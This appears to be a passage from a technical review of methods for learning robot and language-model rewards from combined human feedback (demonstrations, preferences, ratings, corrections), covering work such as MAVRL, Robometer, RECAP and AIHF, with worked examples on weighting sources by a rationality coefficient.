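Combining preferences with good demonstrations consistently worked well, but never clearly better than good demonstrations alone. The combination scored higher on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking, but by less than the margin of error, and lower on the other two. Failed demonstrations raised the score on Cliff Walking, where the main thing to learn is what to avoid. They lowered it sharply on Half Cheetah and Ant, which suggests that running robots learn less from a failed demonstration than from another good one.

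The simulated demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so they were better than most people could provide. With worse demonstrations, preferences might add more. LEOPARD's rule of ranking demonstrations above everything the agent does would then cause problems, as it would on Enduro, where the agents outplayed the expert.

### What comparisons and averages lose

Turning all feedback into comparisons lets one network learn from every kind of feedback, but it discards how strong each preference is. Ibarz and colleagues partly blame this for the agent's failure on Seaquest, where rescuing divers is worth far more than shooting enemies.

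Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that comparisons also cannot record that both options are bad. Their method, R4, learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". It takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between each rank and the human rating. In simulated robot tasks, R4 matched or beat earlier methods based on ratings or preferences.

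However, R4 uses only the order of the classes. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings and exact ranks, its solutions are exactly the rewards that put the classes in the right order. A reward that makes "good" barely better than "neutral" therefore fits as well as one that makes it far better. The squared error that Metz and colleagues use for ratings preserves the size of the difference but requires people to use the scale consistently.

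Comparisons that the person never made can also exaggerate the evidence. Suppose one candidate reward puts a demonstration 1 point above each of 100 alternatives, while another gives them all the same reward. If we count these as 100 independent comparisons, the demonstration favours the first candidate by about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 1. If we count them as one choice from 101 options, as in LEOPARD's formula, the ratio is only 2.7 to 1. The person acted once, so the second figure is more reasonable. Mehta and Losey write their loss as an average over the deformed copies, which avoids this inflation, but their procedure adds the copies to the training data one at a time. They note that the number of copies determines how much weight each kind of feedback gets.

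Some feedback doesn't fit an ordering. Brown and colleagues offer no ordering for a push on a robot's arm or a spoken instruction, because neither is a choice between trajectories the learner has seen.

Averaging separate reward models, one for each kind of feedback, avoids forcing all feedback into one format, so ratings can stay numerical. But one kind of feedback then can't fill the gaps in another. Suppose a person demonstrates trajectory D and later says they prefer trajectory E to D. A third trajectory, X, is random behaviour. The numbers below are invented, and those marked with an asterisk are guesses about a trajectory that was not in the model's training data.

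| | D | E | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on demonstrations | 2 | −1* | −2 |
| Model trained on preferences | −1 | 1 | 0* |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| One model trained on both | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The average ranks D above E, even though the person preferred E, because the first model's guess about E outweighs the second model's evidence. A single model has to fit both pieces of feedback, so it ranks E first and X last.

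Weighting each model by its certainty should help, because the first model should have high uncertainty about E. But a network's estimate of its own uncertainty is often wrong for unfamiliar inputs, and Metz and colleagues list poor calibration as a possible reason for their mixed results. Rescaling the outputs before averaging stops a model with large outputs from dominating, but it also gives a model that has learned almost nothing the same spread of rewards as one that has learned a great deal.

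## How much weight should each source get, and what happens when the weights are wrong?

When two pieces of feedback disagree, no single reward can fit both perfectly, so the learner needs a way to decide which counts for more. In the reward-rational choice model, Jeon and colleagues do this by giving each piece of feedback its own rationality coefficient, β. The higher the β the learner assumes for a source, the more that source can change the learner's belief about the reward.

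### β as a weight

In a simpler version of the rug example, the robot gives equal probability to just two candidate rewards, "goal and rug" and "goal only". The person demonstrates the path across the rug, perhaps because of a slip at the controls. The robot then asks them to compare the two paths to the goal, and they choose the one around the rug.

The demonstration is a choice from the same four trajectories as before. With β at 1, the probability of demonstrating the path across the rug is 0.105 under "goal and rug" and 0.440 under "goal only", so the demonstration favours "goal only" by 4.2 to 1. The answer favours "goal and rug", but only by 0.88 to 0.50, or 1.8 to 1. After combining the two, the robot assigns a probability of 70 percent to "goal only".

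The table shows what happens if the robot assumes a lower β for the demonstration and keeps the answer's β at 1.

| β for the demonstration | Demonstration favours "goal only" by | Answer favours "goal and rug" by | Final belief in "goal and rug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.61 |

With β at 0.1, the robot concludes from the same feedback that the rug probably does matter.

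The formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so doubling every reward and halving every β would change nothing. A β of 1 therefore means little unless it is compared with the β values for other sources.

Designers can also multiply each source's loss by a chosen number, but this is not the same as changing β. Multiplying the answer's loss by 3 counts the answer three times, which would raise its odds in favour of "goal and rug" to 5.5 to 1 and reverse the original conclusion. Raising the answer's β could not do this, however high it went. A person who cares only about the goal would still pick each path half the time, so one answer can never favour "goal and rug" by more than 2 to 1. Researchers can also check β against data because it is an assumption about a person, which a loss weight is not.

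Sampling rates work like loss weights. If a training program draws each correction twice as often as each preference, the correction counts twice as much. Baur and colleagues point out that such design choices determine each source's influence in Mehta and Losey's method. AIHF, a joint training objective for language models, also has a weight set by hand.

### Estimating β for each kind of feedback

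Many methods set β to 1 for every source, or leave it out, which has the same effect. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether β is worth estimating separately for each kind of feedback. Their robot moves around a grid of tiles in four colours and has to learn the reward for each colour.

The procedure starts with a calibration phase, in which a person receives a known reward function and gives feedback as if it were their own. The program then looks for the β that makes this feedback most probable. The simulations used four calibration rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each. The robot then learned an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

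When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. The default β of 1 worked much worse for people who were less reliable than it assumes. For more reliable people, the default led to behaviour about as good as the true β did, but the learned reward values were less accurate.

The rug example helps explain why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If the robot sets β to 3 for the one clumsy demonstration, that demonstration favours "goal only" by about 200 to 1. Each answer about the two paths counts for at most 2 to 1, so the person would have to give at least eight answers to outweigh it. Underestimating β for a careful person mostly slows learning. A demonstration of the path around the rug favours "goal and rug" by 1.8 to 1 when β is 1, and still favours it when β is 0.1, though only by 1.1 to 1.

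Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Even when the person never makes mistakes, another reward can explain the feedback better than the true one. If someone always picks A because it is slightly better than B, a candidate reward that makes A much better will fit their choices more closely. Ghosal and colleagues state that this can't happen, whatever β the robot assumes, but their proof leaves out the likelihood's denominator. Still, the true reward never makes an error-free choice less likely than a random pick would, so an underestimated β can't turn good feedback into strong evidence against the true reward.

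Real people also make systematic mistakes, which no value of β describes exactly. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, people who paid attention only to the most intense moment of a trajectory, and people who were too optimistic about outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two. When simulated people had both of those biases at once, average regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with the fitted one, on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour. A learner with a perfect model of the biases had a regret of 0.05.

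Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best β varied from one reward function to another, so a value from the calibration phase did not transfer well. For some levels of optimism, all the candidate rewards also explained the behaviour about equally badly. Fitting β also made little difference to what the robot learned from short-sighted stops.

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback the robot should request. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when people were unreliable, even if β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A nearly random demonstration often reveals little, whereas the robot can choose a comparison between two options that differ in a useful way.

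The advice to guess low has an exception. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1), but the robot assumed a β of 1 for both. Because it underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, it failed to ask for the feedback that would have helped most. Correcting the β it used to choose its requests mattered more here than correcting the β it used to interpret the answers.

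Seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the program at six steps a second and letting the robot keep sliding if the person did not press a key in time. For each reward function, they fitted β on the other four. This significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and learning when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The tests appear to treat the 35 trials as independent although each person contributed five, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

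The participants could see the reward function on the screen. Calibration outside a laboratory would require people to pursue an assigned goal about as reliably as they pursue their own. Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating β and the unknown reward together, but they did not test this.

### When the model of the person is wrong in other ways

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared a learner that knew what kind of bias a simulated person had with one that always assumed a Boltzmann person. The wrong assumption did much more damage than the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. That learner used a fixed β of 10, so overconfidence may account for some of the damage. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered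 the assumed β for short-sighted demonstrators, the loss shrank.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) asks how small the error in the model of the person has to be. It measures this error as the KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts.

Their first theorem applies to continuous actions, such as a spacecraft's thrust. For any model of human behaviour and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour almost matches the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence, and for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely ones, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing the model only in a tiny region around each demonstrated action. These regions are too small to affect the KL divergence much, but they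 contain all the learner's data.

A real person is unlikely to differ from the model in exactly those places. The second theorem rules such cases out by assuming that the log-probability of each action curves downwards as the reward's parameters change. Roughly, if raising a parameter has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Then:

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

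Here c is the minimum curvature. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so a more accurate model of the person gives a tighter guarantee. Neural-network reward models do not generally meet the condition.

Hong and colleagues then tested the relationship in grid worlds and on Lunar Lander. One Lunar Lander test used demonstrations from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the combined demonstrations and treated that program as the true person. They started with a model of a near-optimal pilot and gradually mixed in the imitation. The error in the learned reward fell steadily as the model improved, with no sign of the sudden failures that the first theorem allows. However, each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad,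 and a small error has more ways to matter when there are many parameters.

The learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

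The clumsy demonstration on the rug may have a similar explanation. Perhaps the controls ruled out the path around the rug, so the person could only cross the rug or stop on it. Crossing then has probability 0.88 under both rewards, so the demonstration provides no evidence about the rug. A robot that assumes all four trajectories were available treats the demonstration as 4.2-to-1 evidence that the rug doesn't matter.

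Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch in four grid worlds with lava. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration available to them. In the table, regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Mismatch | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Each side has options that the other lacks, but both have the best one | −0.001 |
| The robot knows all the person's options, but also assumes a better one that the person lacked | 0.228 |
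| Each side has options that the other lacks, and only the robot's set has the best one | 2.059 |

The last average comes from a few very bad results among 24 trials. The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, but the highest regret in a single trial was 24.7. In such cases, the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes they had. For example, someone who must choose between two bad paths picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot compares that path with shorter, cleaner ones that the person never had, and infers that the person likes lava and long journeys.

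Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming a large choice set, because the disasters happened only when the person had options that the robot did not know about. But a larger set is more likely to include a better option that the person lacked, and this mismatch also caused some regret.

### MAVRL: one reward and a likelihood for each source

Baur and colleagues designed MAVRL, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, to avoid hand-set weights between sources. One neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean reward and a variance, which together represent the learner's belief. Each kind of feedback then has its own likelihood under that shared reward:

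- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- Demonstrations are a series of Boltzmann choices between actions.
- For ratings, a set of cutpoints divides total reward into bands, such as one to five stars, and some noise affects which band the person picks.
- Stops depend on how far the robot's actions have fallen behind the best ones.

The likelihoods for demonstrations and stops depend on the long-term reward of each action, which a second network estimates. Training minimises:

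loss = sum of the negative log-likelihoods for all types + λ_KL × (distance from the initial belief) + λ_TD × (mismatch between the two networks)

No term sets the importance of a demonstration relative to a preference. As the rug example showed, the noise parameters determine how much influence each source has, and somebody has to choose them: β for preferences and demonstrations, the cutpoints for ratings, and two numbers that describe how readily a person presses stop. Baur and colleagues write that the learner could estimate these parameters too. The two regularisers, λ_KL and λ_TD, also need tuning, and λ_TD must be above zero for demonstrations and stops to work.

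The published objective also averages the log-likelihood within each type of data and then adds the averages, whereas Bayes' rule would add the log-likelihoods of every item. With one demonstration and 64 preferences, averaging gives the demonstration 64 times as much weight relative to each preference as Bayes' rule would. The researchers' search over training settings included an option for importance weighting, which may correct this.

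The tests used only simulated feedback. A score of 100 corresponds to an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 to random behaviour. In the main test, the amount of each type of feedback was fixed, so the full mix had much more data than any single type. On the grids, for example, the mix had 64 preferences, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. A second test gave every condition the same total amount of feedback and used a search to divide it among the types.

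| Environment | Best single type | All four types | Best single type, equal total | All four types, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

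In the main test, the full mix had the highest or joint highest score in four of the six environments. The exceptions were Acrobot, where a double pendulum has to swing upwards, and Lunar Lander. On Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, so adding the other three types made the result worse. (A score above 100 means that the agent trained on the true reward was not optimal.)

The full mix lost its advantage on the grids when the total amount of feedback was held equal. Using all 64 items on one informative type clearly beat splitting them four ways on two of the three grids. The best pairs of types did better still, scoring 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse one. Much of the full mix's lead in the main test therefore came from having more feedback. The equal-total search also scored each setting using the true reward, which a designer working with real people would not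 have.

Baur and colleagues compared MAVRL with averaging separately trained reward models in four environments, and averaging did worse in all of them. On the grid with a trap, averaging scored only 47.3.

The researchers also generated feedback that was much less reliable than the learner assumed. For demonstrations, the true β was 0.1 and the assumed β was 10. On the cliff and sparse grids, the full mix kept at least 90 percent of its score when the preferences, ratings or stops were unreliable, but only 38 and 50 percent when the demonstrations were. On the third grid, it kept 77 percent with unreliable demonstrations. Learners that used only demonstrations kept 19 and 10 percent on the first two grids, so the other sources provided some protection.

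Demonstrations may have been the weak point because each grid had only one, so its errors could not average out, and the learner treated it as almost perfect. This matters in practice because people in the robot-arm studies found demonstrations the hardest feedback to give.

### When sources point to different rewards

Even a good estimate of β does not resolve every conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least one source is misleading, but it is unclear which.

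The table uses invented probabilities to show what happens when a learner multiplies the likelihoods anyway, starting from equal beliefs.

| | Wants cake | Wants toast | Likes both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of what she says | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Probability of what she eats | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Product | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0012 |
| Belief after rescaling | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

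The learner now assigns the highest probability to an explanation that fits neither source well. The result also depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate accurately. If the first number in the table were 0.003 instead of 0.001, the learner's probability that Alice wants cake would jump to 0.56. The small products are a sign that something is wrong with the model, but rescaling hides them.

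A common alternative is to learn a reward from each source and average the two. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheaper ones. The reward learned from her statement subtracts 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, and the reward learned from her past choices subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour.

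| Flight | Reward from what she says | Reward from past choices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

Averaging the two rewards leads the assistant to choose the five-hour flight, which neither reward ranks first. It also leaves the assistant with a single reward and no doubt about it, so the assistant has no reason to check with Alice before booking.

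Averaging makes more sense when both rewards are correct but belong to different people. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, maximising a fixed weighted sum of people's rewards leads to an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The weights then express how much each person's wishes should count, which is an ethical choice, not a matter of reliability. The rewards also need comparable scales. If toast earns 1 under one reward and cake earns 0.7 under the other, the sum always favours toast.

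When one of the rewards is probably wrong, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue for staying uncertain. The assistant should treat all four flights as possible and ask Alice. If it has to act before it can ask, it should avoid steps that rule out any plausible goal.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) uses two reward functions to build a belief about the true reward. It simulates a set of trajectories, some from an agent that follows the first reward and the rest from an agent that follows the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the whole set. Repeating this with different proportions of the two kinds of trajectory produces many candidate rewards. The researchers prove that following any of these candidates is, on average, at least as good for the person as following the worse of the two original rewards.

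A broader version, MIRD-IF, allows for each source being right about some features and wrong about others. In a simulated kitchen, an agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough for either cake or toast. One reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, because the original rewards would lead only to cake or toast. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone in case both sources had overvalued them and the person wanted pasta.

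The better behaviour depends on how much the designer trusts the sources. A broader belief is more likely to include the true reward, but it leads the agent to do less before it gets an answer. Both versions take a lot of computation, because every candidate requires a new round of inverse reinforcement learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested them only in this small kitchen, and did not test how well an agent could use the resulting beliefs to choose questions.

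## Do large robot models trained on many tasks still use both sources?

The methods described so far learn one task at a time, often from one person. Researchers have also built robot models that cover many tasks and many kinds of robot. Some are reward models, which rate how well a robot in a video is following an instruction. Others are policies, which control the robot's movements.

Large reward models and robot policies both still combine demonstrations with other feedback, but that feedback rarely comes from people comparing two attempts. The best-documented reward model gets most of its comparisons from automatic labels and records of success and failure. The policies rely on human corrections. Few papers remove one source to measure what it contributed.

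### Learning progress from successful demonstrations

These reward models usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. In a successful demonstration video with T frames, frame t gets a target progress value of t/T. This is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning because it doesn't require inferring what the demonstrator wanted. The instruction states the goal, and the method assumes steady progress towards it.

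Demonstrations alone contain no failures, so a model trained only on them may give high rewards to bad attempts. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, created artificial failures by playing part of a demonstration backwards. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a six-frame video of a robot reaching for a cup:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
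|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Progress target | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Rewound frames | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress target | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

The reversed part looks like the robot dropping the cup. ReWiND also pairs videos with the wrong instruction and sets their progress to zero.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created examples of failure in a similar way. It paired videos of successful attempts with instructions that the robot had not followed, and cut other videos short. Its model learned from 45,000 episodes to score a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Neither ReWiND nor RoboReward trains on comparisons.

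### Robometer: adding comparisons

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, added a comparison loss. Bıyık is one of the senior co-authors. The training data contain about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with some videos of people. About 140,000 trajectories come from collections that include failed attempts. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks an instruction and two videos, and takes eight frames from each.
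2. The model predicts the progress at each frame of the first video.
3. It predicts whether the robot has completed the task at each of those frames.
4. It predicts which video follows the instruction better.
5. Training adds the three losses with equal weight.

The program skips the progress loss when it has no reliable progress target for the first video. After training, the model can score a single video, and its progress prediction is the reward.

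For the comparison loss, the model takes both videos as input together and predicts the winner through a separate output, rather than applying the Bradley-Terry formula to two separate rewards. The comparisons therefore shape the reward only through the network that the outputs share, and the progress scores can disagree with the predicted winner. This still worked much better than a Bradley-Terry version, scoring 0.64 rather than 0.33 on the ranking measure explained below.

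The comparisons come from three places:

| Better video | Worse video | What supplies the label |
|---|---|---|
| A successful or higher-scoring attempt | A failed or lower-scoring attempt at the same task | Success and failure records, or existing scores |
| A video that matches the instruction | A video of a different task | The instruction stored with each video |
| Part of a demonstration played forwards | A rewound version | The program that made it |

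Liang and colleagues did not ask people any new comparison questions. The clearest human judgements are the partial-success scores that human evaluators had given to a collection of 12,379 trajectories, about 1 percent of the total. Most of the trajectories in the mixed collections come from simulators. The comparisons therefore mainly teach the model whether a robot did the task, and teach it little about how a person would like it done.

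Comparisons also make some flawed demonstrations usable. In one collection of 108,118 trajectories, the recordings run on for very different lengths of time after the task is finished, so t/T, the fraction of the recording elapsed, is a poor measure of progress. Liang and colleagues used that collection only for comparisons.

### What the comparisons add

The main ablation compared three trained versions of the model. The table shows how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means a ranking no better than chance. The gap is the average difference in final reward between successful and failed attempts.

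| Training | Ranking, new real scenes | Gap, new real scenes | Ranking, new simulated tasks | Gap, new simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

If there are no ties, a ranking score of 0.31 means that the model orders about 66 percent of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82 percent. (An appendix gives slightly lower ranking scores for the first two versions in real scenes, 0.29 and 0.51.)

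In the simulated test, the versions in the first and second rows learned from the same 1,709 successful demonstrations. The program built the comparisons by rewinding videos and mixing up tasks, so the improvement from the first row to the second did not require a new source of feedback. Much of the benefit therefore came from using demonstrations differently.

The third version added 1,929 failed attempts, which more than doubled the number of trajectories. No version added the same number of demonstrations instead, so the test does not separate the value of failures from the value of more data.

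Another test removed one kind of comparison at a time. In the real scenes, the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.59 without comparisons between attempts of different quality, to 0.56 without comparisons between tasks, and to 0.48 without rewound videos. The artificial failures thus contributed more than the recorded ones.

Liang and colleagues found that comparisons improve a reward learned from demonstrations. They did not train a version without the progress loss, so their results don't show how much demonstrations would improve a reward learned from comparisons alone.

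A reward model that ranks behavior better does not necessarily train a better robot. Metz and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy did not reliably predict how well an agent would learn from it. In newer work, however, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and final performance on three simulated tasks. Liang and colleagues found that policies learned faster on two simulated tasks with the full model's reward than with either reduced version.

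Another test used a real arm, which had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. An existing policy succeeded 20 percent of the time. After about 45 minutes of reinforcement learning, it reached 85 percent with Robometer's reward and 55 percent with RoboReward's, which often gave a full score when the arm picked up the wrong object.

Robometer also had far more data, so that result does not isolate the effect of the comparison loss. When trained on RoboReward's data, Robometer had a ranking score of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size. Training on Robometer's own larger dataset raised the score to 0.64, so the extra data seem to have mattered more than the change in training method.

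*TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that pairwise judgements match human preferences better than single scores do, but that the two often contradict each other. Training one model on both can therefore introduce noise.

### Robot policies learn from corrections

A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The company Physical Intelligence trained one to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the method, called RECAP:

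1. The policy trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. It then imitates demonstrations of the target task, as in SFT.
3. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
4. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a very low value.
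5. A program uses these predictions to mark each of the robot's actions as positive or negative. It marks every human correction as positive.
6. The policy trains on all the data, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is working, the input is normally set to "positive".

The mark depends on the action's advantage, which measures how much faster or slower the robot progressed than expected. Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot has used 50 steps to get 70 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is 20. If the second prediction were 380, the advantage would be −30. The program sets a threshold for each task, usually so that about 40 percent of the new data count as positive.

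RECAP fixes its reward in advance rather than inferring it from demonstrations or preferences. Each step subtracts one point, and failure adds a large penalty. The success labels resemble the binary ratings in INQUIRE, and the corrections are short demonstrations that start from the robot's mistakes.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
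| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

On the varied laundry and espresso tasks, the new data more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the policy after step 2. Amin and colleagues did not repeat any of these tasks without the corrections, so the share of the gain that came from people is unknown.

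Corrections are not always necessary. In the T-shirt task, the robot's hourly output rose by 50 percent over two rounds without them. But this was an easy case, because the policy already succeeded almost every time and mainly needed to get faster. Amin and colleagues argue that corrections are useful for fixing large mistakes but not for subtle improvements such as speed.

In another test, the robot learned to stop folding a shirt with its collar facing down, and succeeded 97 percent of the time. The main text describes this as learning without corrections, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test. The result is therefore weak evidence that corrections can be left out.

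### Other ways to combine the sources

Two papers from autumn 2026 use similar data in different ways. In *PACER*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to take apart computer motherboards. Their policy learns from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts. The corrections show it how to recover from its mistakes, which clean demonstrations may not cover.

PACER weights each recorded action by its source and by how much progress it made compared with other actions from that source. Actions from clear failures get a weight of zero. Liu and colleagues trained a policy with each of eight weight settings and chose one using held-out recordings. The chosen policy succeeded in 87 of 100 trials, compared with 79 for weights based on fixed geometry and 54 for ordinary fine-tuning. These results do not show how much each source contributed. The weights are loss weights chosen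 by search, not estimates of how reliable each source is.

*VLA-Precision* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained robots for chemistry tasks that require high precision. The policy first learns from demonstrations, then practises with a person able to take over. It imitates successful and corrected actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the long-term reward of each action and learns partly from a loss that ranks actions.

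Imitation and the critic are meant to help each other. Imitation quickly improves the robot's attempts, which gives the critic better data, and the critic's estimates guide further improvement. The average success rate across nine tasks was 98.3 percent, but we can't tell from that figure how much each part contributed. Su and colleagues describe people giving demonstrations and taking over from the robot, not answering comparison questions, so the result provides little evidence about human preferences.

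Other recent methods also start with demonstrations. *EXPO-FT* (2026) uses them until the policy succeeds about 40 percent of the time, then switches to reinforcement learning with human corrections. After the demonstrations, *ALOE* (2026) keeps both successful and failed attempts, along with human corrections. A correction can also serve as a comparison, since it suggests that the person's action was better than the robot's. According to Liu and colleagues, *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) turns interventions into such preference pairs.

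### Did active questioning survive?

None of these large systems chooses questions by information gain. Robometer's program samples its comparisons from stored videos. With RECAP and EXPO-FT, the person decides when to step in. PACER comes closest to targeting its data collection. Its researchers collected extra demonstrations only for the parts of the job where the first policy had not succeeded, a rule that doesn't require a belief about the reward.

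One likely reason is that information gain is most useful when every answer takes a person's time, whereas a program can label a million stored videos with little human effort. Choosing questions also requires a measure of uncertainty about the reward and, as Bıyık notes, a new optimisation for every question.

Researchers still use active questioning to learn about individual users. Bıyık describes using it to learn which walking pattern suits the wearer of a robotic exoskeleton, where each comparison takes physical effort. For general-purpose robots, Bıyık proposes training on large datasets in the factory, then adapting each robot to its user with actively collected feedback, including preferences. Records of task success cannot replace the user's answers at that stage, because two people may both want their laundry folded but disagree about how.

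## How does language model training already combine demonstrations and preferences?

Developers of language models usually use demonstrations first and preferences second, as DemPref does. They train the SFT model on the demonstrations and the reward model only on the preferences. But the KL penalty keeps the final model close to the SFT model, so the final model follows the sum of two rewards, one from the demonstrations and one from the preferences.

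### Why the stages add up to a sum of rewards

*Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares this sum with a single reward fitted to both datasets. The derivation below follows an earlier version of the paper, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024).

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, R_P(y) the reward learned from preferences, and λ the strength of the KL penalty. The last stage maximises:

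Σ π(y) · [R_P(y) − λ · log(π(y) / π_SFT(y))]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives:

−λ · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / (π_SFT(y) · exp(R_P(y)/λ)))

Apart from a constant, this is −λ times the KL divergence between π and the policy below, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is smallest when the two are identical, so the best policy is:

π*(y) = π_SFT(y) · exp(R_P(y)/λ) / Z

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of this well-known result. Li and colleagues then treat the SFT model as if it were following a reward too. Under the Boltzmann model, that implicit reward is R_D(y) = λ · log π_SFT(y), plus any constant. Substituting it gives:

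π*(y) ∝ exp((R_D(y) + R_P(y)) / λ)

The final model therefore chooses like a Boltzmann-rational person with a rationality coefficient of 1/λ, whose reward is the sum of R_D, the reward implicit in the demonstrations, and the reward learned from preferences. R_D influences every response, even though nobody writes it down.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and colleagues, 2022) interprets the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The posterior is a distribution over responses, whereas DemPref's belief is a distribution over reward functions. The reward here is a single best guess.

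The formula also describes the target policy, which a real training run may not reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point.

### AIHF: one reward for both datasets

Li and colleagues call their alternative Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It looks for the reward R that maximises:

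w × (average log-probability of the demonstrations under π_R) + (average log-probability of the preferences under R)

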